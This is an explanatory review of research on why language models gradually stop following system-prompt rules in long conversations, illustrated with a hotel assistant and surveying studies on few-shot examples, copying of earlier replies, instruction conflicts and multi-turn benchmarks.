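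In one of these tasks, the agent had to remove some songs from a Spotify queue. One of the three samples showed how to read the queue, but none showed how to delete songs from it. The expensive model deleted the songs from back to front, so the positions of those it still had to delete didn't shift. The cheap model failed to remove them.

The 33 out of 48 figure probably overstates the role of gaps. The judge was instructed to say what the samples "fail to teach", which encourages it to find a gap, and almost any mistake can be described as something no sample showed. Sarukkai and colleagues acknowledge that attribution by a language model is imperfect. They also examined only failures, so the analysis doesn't show how often the cheap model succeeded despite a similar gap. The expensive model completed all 53 tasks without any samples, so a missing sample may matter most to a model that couldn't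 have done the task unaided.

The software in this experiment chose new examples at every step. A hotel's assistant has less help in this respect, because an ordinary system prompt contains the same three example dialogues whether the guest asks about parking or reports a death.

### Samples near the boundary

A model learns more from some examples than from others about where one rule stops and another begins. Software that selects examples from a large collection usually picks those most similar to the new query. Omidvartehrani, Daviran and colleagues (2026) point out in *EDGELM* that the most similar examples often all have the same answer, so they reinforce the model's first guess without showing what would make it wrong. Their method, EdgeLM, looks for examples close to a decision boundary, where a small difference in the input changes the correct answer.

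EdgeLM runs the model on a pool of items with known answers, without examples in the prompt, and records its mistakes. For each new query, it ranks the pool by similarity to the query and picks five items as examples. Some of the five cover the "data edge". If the most similar items don't show the variety of answers among items near the query, EdgeLM swaps in nearby items with different answers. The rest cover the "model edge". These are the most similar items that the model got wrong, each shown with both the wrong answer and the correct one.

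The researchers tested five models on five kinds of task involving tables of data, such as finding corrupted entries or deciding whether two records describe the same product. They scored most tasks by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. EdgeLM matched or beat the alternatives in nearly all 25 combinations of model and task. Its advantage over similar samples was largest in spotting anomalies, which are rare by definition. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.35 on that task without samples, 0.55 with random ones, 0.81 with the most similar ones and 0.98 with EdgeLM. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a stronger model, already scored 0.98 with similar samples, so EdgeLM had little room to improve the result. Each kind of edge also beat random samples when it was used for all five samples.

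In the hotel example, the equivalent of a data edge would be a second cancellation that resembles the one about the meeting but calls for a different reply. But EdgeLM can only find boundaries within a pool of items whose correct answers are known, and an author who has never thought of a death in the family will not have put that case in the pool. Table entries also have one correct answer, whereas there is seldom a single correct reply to a grieving guest.

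### When added samples lower accuracy

Examples can also make a model worse at a task it could already do. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues had a language model write instructions for 24 simple tasks and kept the instructions that scored best without examples. Adding examples then lowered the accuracy of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, on three tasks: finding rhymes, naming the larger of two animals and giving the second letter of a word.

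The researchers attributed the sharp drop in rhyming performance to a conflict between the instruction and the samples. Most of the winning instructions told the model to repeat the input word, which scored almost perfectly because every word rhymes with itself. The samples, however, paired each word with a different word that rhymed, such as "sing" with "ring". The drop was smaller when the researchers chose the instruction by its score with samples present. A similar conflict could arise at the hotel if the author added a sentence about bereavement but kept three samples that all end with a cheerful offer.

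Simple examples may also make a hard question look easy. *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and Li, 2023) had models write their own examples before answering, and found that these were sometimes so simple that the model misjudged the difficulty of the real question. In *TEMPER* (2026), eight worked examples lowered average accuracy on school mathematics problems from 80.9% to 74.9%, probably because they constrained how the models reasoned. Three routine bookings could similarly lead an assistant to treat the next message as routine.

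Adding too many examples can also make models perform worse. Tang and colleagues asked seven models to sort software requirements into two categories, with up to 160 examples in the prompt. GPT-4o and three others did best with roughly five to twenty examples, then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse from the start. *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025) found that older models got worse at classifying rows of data after 16 examples. Having the model derive general rules from the examples reduced this decline, which suggests that the models had relied too much on individual cases.

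Dwivedi and Soni found no number of samples that suited all five models they tested. The models sorted 200 news articles into four categories, and the table gives their F1 scores by number of samples.

| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
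| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Some of these swings may have little to do with how well the models understood the news. The researchers cut replies off after 20 tokens, so a model that began with an explanation could be marked wrong because it was cut off before naming the category. They also had to fix their scoring program after it misread many of the replies from Llama 3.3 70B.

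Most of the models in these studies are small or old, and newer ones can make good use of many examples. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra had to infer the layout of a network and predict a position in it without reasoning in writing first. Its accuracy passed 80% with 32 examples. But all of these tasks have short, fixed answers, so none of the studies measures how examples affect a long conversation.

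### What samples convey better than rules

Examples are still useful because some things are hard to describe. Reynolds and McDonell recommended them for tasks that need an unusual format, and for cases where examples are clearer than any description of the task. For instance, it is easier to show a model a confirmation message with the dates, room type and booking number in a particular layout than to describe that layout.

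Examples may also help with matters of judgement. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by only 1–3%, but by nearly 4% on detecting sarcasm, where people find it hard to state the criteria. Tone is also hard to define. An instruction to be "warm but not gushing" doesn't specify how warm is too warm, while a sample reply shows a particular level of warmth to match. But the reply also has a length, a closing line and an implied rule about fees, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the features the author meant it to copy from the rest. The model's own earlier replies in the conversation, thirteen of them by turn 14, pose the same problem.

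## When earlier replies set a pattern that overrides the instruction

A model's earlier replies act as demonstrations, even unintentionally. If the hotel assistant has kept every reply under 80 words, its history supports rule 2. But if it wrote 120 words at turn 6 because the guest asked about parking, breakfast and the pool in one message, the history now contains an example of breaking the rule, which makes another long reply more likely. The guest can't see the system prompt, so she has no reason to object, and the lapse goes uncorrected.

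Transcripts alone can't show that a model is copying its own earlier replies. If it exceeds the 80-word limit at turns 6 and 9, the user's messages at those turns may both have been hard to answer that briefly. To isolate the effect, researchers write the earlier replies themselves and vary only those.

### An instruction against a run of contrary replies

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, built a simple version of this test. In the first message, the user tells the model to follow a certain behavior, *T*, in every answer and asks a factual question. The researchers wrote the first *N* replies in advance, and all of them show a different behavior, *P*. The user keeps asking questions without commenting on this. The model then writes its own answer to a new question, which passes if it shows *T* and fails if it shows *P*.

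For example, *T* might be to answer "USA" to every question, while the prewritten replies all say "EU". These replies directly contradict the instruction, whereas the distractor cases in RealGuardrails fill the input with an unrelated task.

The researchers tested 13 models with twelve values of *N* from 1 to 50, using 35 sets of questions for each combination of model, instruction and *N*. Five instructions asked for a fixed output, such as "USA" or "The earth is round", whatever the question. The other eight set a task that required a full reply, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies had translated into French, or writing casually when the earlier replies were formal.

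On average, models followed the instruction in 27% of fixed-output trials and 43% of task trials. Half the values of *N* were eight or lower, so these averages mostly reflect fairly short runs of contrary replies. The table shows each model's average and the first value of *N* at which it followed the instruction no more than half the time.

| Model | Fixed output: average | Half or less at | Tasks: average | Half or less at |
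|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
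| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

The median model fell to half after 2 contrary replies with fixed outputs and 6 with tasks. The averages were higher, at 7 and 12, because a few models were more resistant. A model that takes longer to fall to half doesn't always have a higher average. On tasks, GPT-5.2 took 43 replies but had a lower average than Claude Opus 4.6, which took 22.

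General ability explains little of the difference in resistance between models. Resistance did not correlate significantly with scores on a hard science test or a test of instruction following, with either fixed outputs or tasks, though both correlations were positive for tasks. Camassa and Shiller could not explain why the two Llama models did so well, but suggest that Meta may have emphasised system prompts in training.

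However, they could compare OLMo 3.1 32B at three stages of its training. After fine-tuning on sample replies alone, it followed the instruction in 4% of trials in both families. Training on preferences between pairs of replies raised the rate to 11% with fixed outputs and 22% with tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning did not raise either rate further.

### Repetitive replies are easier to copy

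The two families differ in more than one way, since the tasks require the model to engage with the question and also produce replies that vary from turn to turn. To separate these factors, Camassa and Shiller tested two more kinds of instruction on three models. One told the model to classify each question as science or humanities in a single word, which requires attention to the question but produces repetitive replies. The other told it to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal or a geographical topic, which produces varied replies.

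| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Write about an animal | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Having to read the question helped Gemma and GPT-5.2 little, but varied replies made them at least as resistant as they were on the original tasks. Camassa and Shiller suggest that identical short replies trigger a simple copying mechanism, which varied text triggers less strongly. Llama 3.3 did worse with varied replies, so the evidence for this explanation comes from two models.

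If this holds more widely, a model will copy some parts of its earlier replies more than others. The hotel assistant's answers about rooms and parking vary with the question, but rule 5 requires every reply to end with an offer to book another stay, and the assistant will probably word that offer much the same way each time. The offer would therefore probably persist longest when the conversation changes.

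### Instructions that agree with training

Models kept following an instruction longer when it matched what they had learned in training. They followed "always say *I love being helpful*" in 32% of trials and "always say *I hate being helpful*" in 18%. For "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat", the figures were 33% and 23%. Swapping the instruction also swapped the pattern, so when the model was told to say that it hated being helpful, all the earlier replies said that it loved being helpful. The gap therefore reflects both an instruction that matched training less well and a pattern that matched it better.

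Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for much of the effect. It followed the congenial instructions in 87% of trials and the uncongenial ones in 6%, while most of the other models showed gaps of about ten points or less. The effect was also less consistent when models had to express a liking or dislike of being helpful in longer answers. GPT-5.2 followed the congenial instruction 48 points more often than the uncongenial one, but Kimi K2 followed the uncongenial one 51 points more often.

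Prompt authors can still cautiously infer that a model may stop following a rule sooner after an earlier reply has departed from it, if the rule goes against the model's training. An example is a rule to charge a bereaved guest "without exceptions".

### Gains and limits of reasoning

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers helped considerably. Hermes-4 70B's rate rose from 2% to 68% with fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% with tasks. GPT-5.2 with a medium amount of reasoning reached 64% with fixed outputs and 92% with tasks. Its gain on fixed outputs is large, but the exact size is uncertain because Camassa and Shiller give its rate without reasoning as 10% in their main results and 17% in this comparison, without explaining the difference.

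Hermes-4's written reasoning shows two ways it still failed. In one trial, it had instructions to translate into Russian, after 43 replies in French. In its reasoning, the model noted the conflict, went back and forth, and concluded that the user must have meant French. In a trial with "USA" and "EU", it correctly identified the earlier replies as mistakes and resolved to answer "USA" from then on, but then answered "EU".

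The first of these failures has some justification, since a user who receives 43 French translations without complaint probably doesn't mind French. Camassa and Shiller therefore told models in advance that someone else had written the earlier replies. Five of the six models followed the instruction more often, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. With only 15 trials for each value of *N*, the average improvement across the six was not statistically significant.

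A model's prediction of its own behaviour can't replace a test. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials, then did so in 93%. Asking for the prediction also changed what some models did next. GPT-5.2's rate of following the instruction rose from 10% to 33%, perhaps because the question reminded it of the instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 41% to 14%.

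### Repeated contradiction of a system prompt

In these trials the instruction came from the user, so they don't show how well a model would keep following a system prompt. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) examined system prompts in *IHDec* before proposing a remedy that changes how a model chooses its tokens. They used formatting rules from IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions. In one example, the system prompt requires two paragraphs in capitals and the user asks for one paragraph in lower case.

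The main test model was ISE, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to mark which role each piece of text came from. Its compliance with the system prompt fell most when the user contradicted the rules in both the earlier and the current message. The table gives average compliance for ISE and three models without such training.

| Model | No conflict, one turn | No conflict, several turns | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns |
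|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISE | 42.1% | 36.0% | 26.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.0% | 75.1% | 31.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 85.6% | 27.7% | 25.8% |

Conflicting instructions lowered compliance in every model, but the effect of adding turns varied. Compared with a single turn, ISE's compliance fell by more than half, the Qwen models' fell slightly, and the ordinary Llama model's doubled. All four models are small, and the results don't support a general claim that longer conversations make a model favor the user's instructions.

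Liu and colleagues tested whether the earlier replies contributed to the decline by replacing them and leaving the user's messages in place. In one version, every reply became "I understand. Let me help you with your request." In another, GPT-4o wrote the replies in response to versions of the user's messages without the conflicting demands. Compliance improved with the neutral text and improved further with GPT-4o's replies. The users' contradictions were the same throughout, so some of the decline must have come from replies in which the assistant had already given in to them.

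Liu and colleagues also measured how much each role's text affected the first token of the next reply. For a role *R*, they defined its influence as

*I*(*R*) = JSD( P(· | full input) ‖ P(· | input without *R*) )

where P is the model's probability distribution over the next token and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In single turns where ISE obeyed the system prompt, the system text usually had more influence than the user's text. Over several turns, it no longer did on average, even when the model obeyed. With the ordinary Llama model, moving the system prompt to the end of the input did not restore its lead, which suggests that distance from the reply wasn't the whole problem. The researchers treat the measure as a diagnostic, because removing text also changes the length of the input and can shift the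 model's output for that reason alone.

### From planted replies to real histories

A real assistant rarely breaks the same rule in the same way at every turn. The Bayesian theory of in-context learning that Tong and colleagues built on gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model weighs two descriptions of the assistant it is playing. The careful one keeps the word limit in 95% of replies and the careless one in 30%. Each lapse multiplies the odds of the careless description by 0.70/0.05, or 14, and each compliant reply multiplies them by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. Starting from even odds, the odds of the careless description after thirteen replies are

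14¹³ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ if all thirteen broke the limit

14² × (0.30/0.95)¹¹ ≈ 0.0006 if two did

On this account, a couple of lapses in an otherwise compliant history should have little effect, because the compliant replies help keep the model following the rule. But the history may also fit a third description, in which the assistant follows the rule with an exception. If both long replies answered messages with several questions, the history fits an assistant that stays within the length limit except when a guest asks several things at once, and the next such message may get a long reply too.

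In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total. At each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number in a list and add it. The researchers made different shares of the earlier totals wrong, then checked whether the model correctly added the next number to the last total given. With a correct history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Using a larger model did not prevent this. Even a partly faulty history can therefore reduce accuracy, at least in arithmetic.

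Unlike in Camassa and Shiller's results, reasoning removed the effect entirely. Qwen3 models that reasoned first were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. The task may explain the difference. A sum has one right answer, and Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer to earlier answers, whereas Hermes-4 used the conversation history in its reasoning to infer what the user wanted. A hotel assistant that has to judge how strictly a rule applies is probably closer to the Hermes-4 case.

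Histories that models produced themselves provide similar but less conclusive evidence. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied agents in eight simulated environments, including mazes and a web shop. As the history grew, the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens when producing the next one, shifted toward its own replies, while the share on user messages stayed about the same. Each token also drew heavily on tokens at the same position in earlier replies, which would be expected if the model were using those replies as templates. Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its full history and 64.9 when it was given only the last six rounds. GPT-4o-mini improved only from 64.6 to 66.0. Cutting the history also shortens the input, so the scores alone don't prove that copying caused the failures.

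A model can also copy incidental details from its earlier replies. In a real conversation from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which introduced a bug. When its previous reply was removed from the conversation, the model wrote correct code.

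An instruction not to repeat a mistake may have no effect while the mistake remains in the conversation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models just after a command they had issued to a piece of software failed. A system prompt telling them not to repeat failed commands left the probability of repetition essentially unchanged. When the error message quoted the failed command, so that it appeared twice, repetition became about twice as likely. Replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong cut the probability by a factor of roughly 550,000, and the models stopped repeating the command word for word. Larger models may respond better to the instruction, and a failed command is easier to copy exactly than a breach of a hotel's rules.

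Earlier replies can cause trouble even when they all followed the instructions. If the hotel's author added a rule to leave out the closing offer after a bereavement, and one first came up at turn 14, the rule would conflict with both the samples and the thirteen earlier replies that correctly ended with the offer. The instruction in Camassa and Shiller's trials at least applied from the first question, whereas this rule would not apply until turn 14.

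## How adherence falls as turns and rules accumulate

If one lapse makes the next more likely, a model should follow a standing rule less well as a conversation goes on. Li and colleagues saw this decline within eight rounds, but in models that are now obsolete. Mu and colleagues saw pass rates fall sharply as they added guardrails, but each guardrail also made the conversation longer. Newer tests run to fifty turns or more, and some vary the numbers of rules and turns separately.

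### Fifty turns with rules from real chats

To build SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues had a language model extract constraints from a public collection of real chats. They kept 1,446 that suited many kinds of task and models rarely followed unprompted. They excluded "Answer in proper English", for example, because models do that anyway. Every constraint in the test therefore requires a model to depart from its defaults, and a model that gradually reverts to them will fail.

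A language model then wrote 50 everyday questions for each of 200 invented users, who never comment on the replies. The researchers ran the same questions under seven schedules of rules, for a total of 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. An LLM judge checked each reply against the rules in force at that turn. The main measure is per-turn accuracy, the share of conversations whose reply at a given turn follows all the rules in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50, on average across eleven models and for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of them.

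| Rules given by the user | Mean fall | Gemini's fall |
|---|---|---|
| One at turn 1 | 26% | about 11% |
| Three at turn 1 | 38% | 25% |
| One at turn 1, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

Canaverde and colleagues' abstract gives falls of 11%, 40% and 9%, which match Gemini's results rather than the averages. The paper writes all these falls as percentages, which could mean percentage points or shares of the starting accuracy. The difference is small when accuracy starts high. For example, a 26% fall from 90% leaves 64% if measured in percentage points and 67% if measured as a share of the starting accuracy.

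Some of the decline under a fixed rule may come from the test's software. When a conversation exceeded the amount of text a model could read, the software dropped the oldest part, which may have included the rule. This cutoff can't explain the 27% fall under the random schedule, where the user had always stated the current rules within the previous fifteen turns. Under that schedule, only Gemini and the largest Qwen3 model stayed above 70% throughout, and most of the others ended below 60%.

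### Adding and replacing rules

Adding rules gradually looks worst partly because the 63% figure compares replies under one rule at turn 1 with replies under three at turn 50. The schedules can be compared fairly once the third rule has arrived, at turn 11 or turn 21, because the number of rules and the length of the conversation are then the same. Models still did worse than when they had received all three rules at the start. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models lose track of earlier rules or fail to combine them with new ones. Forgetting is probably not the only cause, since two of the three rules were more recent than under the other schedule. A model may also treat a new rule as a replacement for an old one, or copy its earlier replies, which didn't have to follow the new rule.

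Small errors add up across rules, as they did in Yang and colleagues' test. Suppose that accuracy on each rule dropped to 0.74 of its starting value, as it did on average with a single rule, and that the rules failed independently. Accuracy on all three would then drop to

0.74³ ≈ 0.41

of its starting value, a fall of 59%. The measured fall with three rules from the start was only 38%. The researchers had checked that each set of three was compatible and that at least one model could meet it, so these rules may have been easier than average. But nothing here suggests that a model drifts faster on each rule because it has several to follow. Having three rules did lower accuracy from the first turn.

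When a user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its turn-1 level, even as late as turn 41. Neither forty turns of history nor copying from earlier replies written under other rules prevented a model from following an instruction it had just received. Copying was strong in Camassa and Shiller's trials, but there the contrary replies came after the instruction, not before it. The recovery didn't last, and accuracy often fell more sharply after a replacement than it had after turn 1. The hotel's five rules don't get this temporary boost, because they stay at the start of the input unless the hotel's software repeats them.

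### Planted conversations

In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) used planted conversations for a test called VerIFY. The user's first message contains a rule, such as starting each response with "Indeed". The researchers fill the next turns with stock questions and answers or everyday dialogue, then check only the model's reply to the last message. Half of the last messages make the rule awkward to follow. For instance, a model that must never use the word "green" is asked what colour grass is on a sunny day.

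The researchers tested 28 rules on four older models from Google and Meta. Compliance was much lower when all the replies planted in the conversation history broke the rule, and the history affected compliance more as conversations got longer. The two smaller models copied earlier replies so readily that they followed a rule no message had stated if every earlier reply followed it. The larger models relied more on the instruction.

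In another test, every planted reply followed the rule except one, which came five turns before the end. The model wrote the remaining replies itself. The table shows how often two of the models followed the rule in the last reply.

| Model and rules | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, all rules | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemma2 27B, all rules | 74% | 34% | 32% |
| Gemma2 27B, style rules | 84% | 9% | 2% |
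| Gemma2 27B, other rules | 65% | 55% | 58% |

Gemma 7B didn't decline at all, perhaps because it was mostly copying from the conversation history, and longer histories had at least as high a share of good examples. Gemma2 27B almost completely stopped following style rules, such as answering in bullet points, but kept following the others. Most of those forbid a word, so a model that has stopped applying the rule will still comply whenever the word doesn't come up. A hotel that checks only for forbidden words could therefore miss most of the drift.

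Gemma2 27B also did better after everyday dialogue with unedited replies than after question-and-answer text that followed the rule every time. The dialogue was shorter, at about 2,800 tokens over fifty turns compared with 4,700, so the amount of text may affect this model more than the number of turns does.

### A score that falls even without drift

In SEQUOR and VerIFY the user states the rules, but in *SysBench* Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put them in the system prompt. They rewrote 500 system prompts from real logs, gave each a five-turn conversation, and had GPT-4o check every reply from 16 models. They measured stability as the average of *R*₁ to *R*₅, where *R*ₙ is the share of conversations in which the first *n* replies all met every relevant constraint. GPT-4o scored highest, at 54.4%.

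As in Mu and colleagues' guardrail test, a conversation counts as failed from its first mistake onward, so this measure falls even if the model doesn't get worse as the conversation goes on. Dividing each *R*ₙ by the previous one is more useful because it gives the share of flawless conversations that stayed flawless for one more turn. The table shows this share for five models, in the 356 conversations where later messages build on earlier ones.

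| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 81% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82% | 78% | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 69% | 66% | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79% | 74% | 72% | 66% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 78% | 73% | 68% | 63% | 51% |

GPT-4o slipped a little after the first turn and then held steady, so most of its apparent decline is a product of the scoring. Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V2 got steadily worse, even though these figures include only conversations without an earlier mistake, where the models had no lapses of their own to copy. If later messages were simply harder, GPT-4o should have declined as well. Five turns are enough to separate models that drift quickly from those that don't, but they are weak evidence of how well a model will follow its instructions at turn 14.

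Elsewhere in the test, mistakes in the history did affect later replies. When Qin and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with correct ones, later replies generally improved, especially in conversations that built on earlier messages. ERNIE-4, which had declined quickly, improved the most.

### Difficult conversations and newer models

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests models on difficulties that are common in real conversations. Every leading model scored below 50%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, scored 41.4%. These models had scored almost perfectly on earlier multi-turn tests, which were evidently too easy.

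Models from 2026 still often fail in such conversations when the tests are hard enough. For *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) wrote 209 Chinese tasks of 12 to 76 turns, based on recurring failures of a real chatbot. They padded the conversations with irrelevant turns, then scored the reply to the last message against a list of requirements. GPT-5.5 did best among 22 configurations of leading models, meeting every requirement in 41.1% of its replies. It scored 77.2% with partial credit, which weights requirements by importance. The table gives the best and worst partial-credit scores for each of the six abilities tested.

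| Ability | Example | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember an early detail | The user has a cat, so no lilies | GPT-5.5, 71% | 19% |
| Follow many accumulated rules | A recipe with format rules, revised repeatedly | GPT-5.4, 87% | 58% |
| Use the latest values | A price that the user raises, then restores | Grok 4.5, 90% | 20% |
| Find items by several conditions | Foliage plants that aren't at the front desk | Grok 4.5, 95% | 44% |
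| Hold back until conditions are met | Quarantine a batch of medicine only after a formal trigger | Claude Opus 4.6, 65% | 50% |
| Resolve a distant reference | "It" means a ticket from 20 turns earlier | Grok 4.5, 78% | 21% |

No model was good at holding back from an action, and models differed less on this ability than on any other. Rule 4 of the hotel prompt requires it, because the assistant may cancel a booking only for the guest who made it, and a distressed user presses the assistant to act at once. Letting models reason first raised overall scores by 7 to 14 points in the five families where the researchers could switch reasoning on and off, but it improved holding back the least.

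Some errors had causes other than forgetting. In a task about flowers, Grok 4.5 retained the earlier detail about a cat and identified lilies as poisonous, yet recommended other flowers that also poison cats. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a price that the user had since changed. Its earlier replies still contained the old price, which conflicted with the update. Removing the assistant's replies from the history reduced errors of this kind, but keeping them helped models recall early details, probably because a reply that mentions the cat repeats that fact closer to the end of the conversation.

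These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for being difficult for models. They also didn't score each turn, so the results can't show whether adherence declines within a conversation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model on SEQUOR, ranked last of the 22 models in this test, with 11.8% of replies meeting every requirement. The strongest models of 2026 would therefore probably decline less on SEQUOR than the eleven that Canaverde and colleagues tested.

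### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues proposed that models drift because they pay less and less attention to the system prompt. A model computes attention many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. In each head the weights on all tokens so far add up to 1, and the system prompt's share of them is

π = ∑ⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) / ∑ᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ)

where *z* scores how relevant a token is to the one the model is about to produce, *j* runs over the tokens of the system prompt, and *i* runs over all tokens so far. Every new message adds terms to the bottom of the fraction, so the share shrinks unless the scores change to make up for it. If all tokens scored the same, a prompt of 200 tokens would have a share of about 5% after 4,000 tokens of conversation. If each of its tokens carried ten times the weight of an ordinary one, it would have a third. A model can therefore learn to resist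 the dilution, at least in part.

The researchers tracked this share in LLaMA2-7B over twelve conversations. In the attention head they illustrate, the share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head weighted all tokens equally, the share would decline smoothly, even within replies. They explain the drops with a simplified mathematical model in which the vectors for the prompt's tokens all point in similar directions. In it, the language model's own text stays close to those directions, but a user's text can point anywhere. If so, a message on a subject that the prompt's author never considered might weaken the prompt's influence more than a message on a familiar subject.

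Qin and colleagues found that the share of attention on the system prompt fell over five turns in the open models they examined, and fell faster in conversations where compliance also declined faster. When they relabelled the same text as a user message, attention to it hardly changed, which suggests that the system role alone does little to protect a prompt from this decline.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that attention decay causes drift, and they strengthened this hypothesis by showing that artificially increasing the prompt's share of attention reduced drift. Their experiment also contains evidence for a second cause. As the two chatbots talked, the one under test lost its own instruction and gradually adopted its partner's, although it could see only the partner's messages and not the partner's system prompt. For example, a chatbot told to speak French might pick up the exuberance of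 a partner told to be joyful. Lost attention can explain why the chatbot stops speaking French, but the exuberance must come from the conversation. Liu and colleagues' result also suggests that lost attention is not the only cause, since moving the system prompt to the end of the input did not restore its influence.

### Whether the decline levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level, although a steady loss of attention might suggest that models eventually stop following their prompts in every conversation. At each turn, they compared the test model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the original goal and the same history. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

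In one experiment, models had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while over eight turns the user asked for increasingly incompatible changes, such as a more conversational style. In another, models played customers of shops and airlines who had goals to pursue. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2 7B. Their divergence went up and down without climbing steadily. To estimate where it settled, the researchers fitted the line

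*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ

where *D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*. If *b* is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the average change is zero at *D*\* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B as a customer, this level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers reminded it of its goal.

A negative *b* is weak evidence that something pulls the model back towards its instructions, because any quantity that fluctuates around a constant also produces a negative *b*. The conversations were also short, and part of the divergence reflects permanent differences between the test model and GPT-4.1 that are unrelated to breaking rules. Still, some compliance results also level off. Gemma2 27B lost 40 points between 10 and 25 turns in VerIFY, then only 2 more by turn 50. But in SEQUOR, accuracy under a single rule kept falling as conversations got longer.

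The two patterns are compatible if models sometimes return to rules they have broken. Suppose that at each turn, a model following a rule has a probability *l* of breaking it, and a model breaking the rule has a probability *r* of returning to it. Compliance then levels off at *r*/(*l* + *r*), however long the conversation lasts.

| Lapse | Return | Compliance after 10 turns | After 50 turns | Long-run level |
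|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 73% | 67% | 67% |
| 5% | 1% | 62% | 20% | 17% |

Adherence levels off in both models, but in the second it does so slowly and at a level too low for any hotel to accept. Leveling off is reassuring only if adherence remains high, which depends as much on how easily a model recovers from a lapse as on how rarely it lapses.

### Long coding sessions

The longest conversations come from programmers, who may work with a coding agent for hundreds or thousands of turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 such sessions, the longest with 2,484 user messages. They copied each session at various points and, in each copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model tends to answer that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but after a long session it may choose Python. A judge scored each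 answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner, and the researchers compared this with the same model's score after meaningless filler text of equal length.

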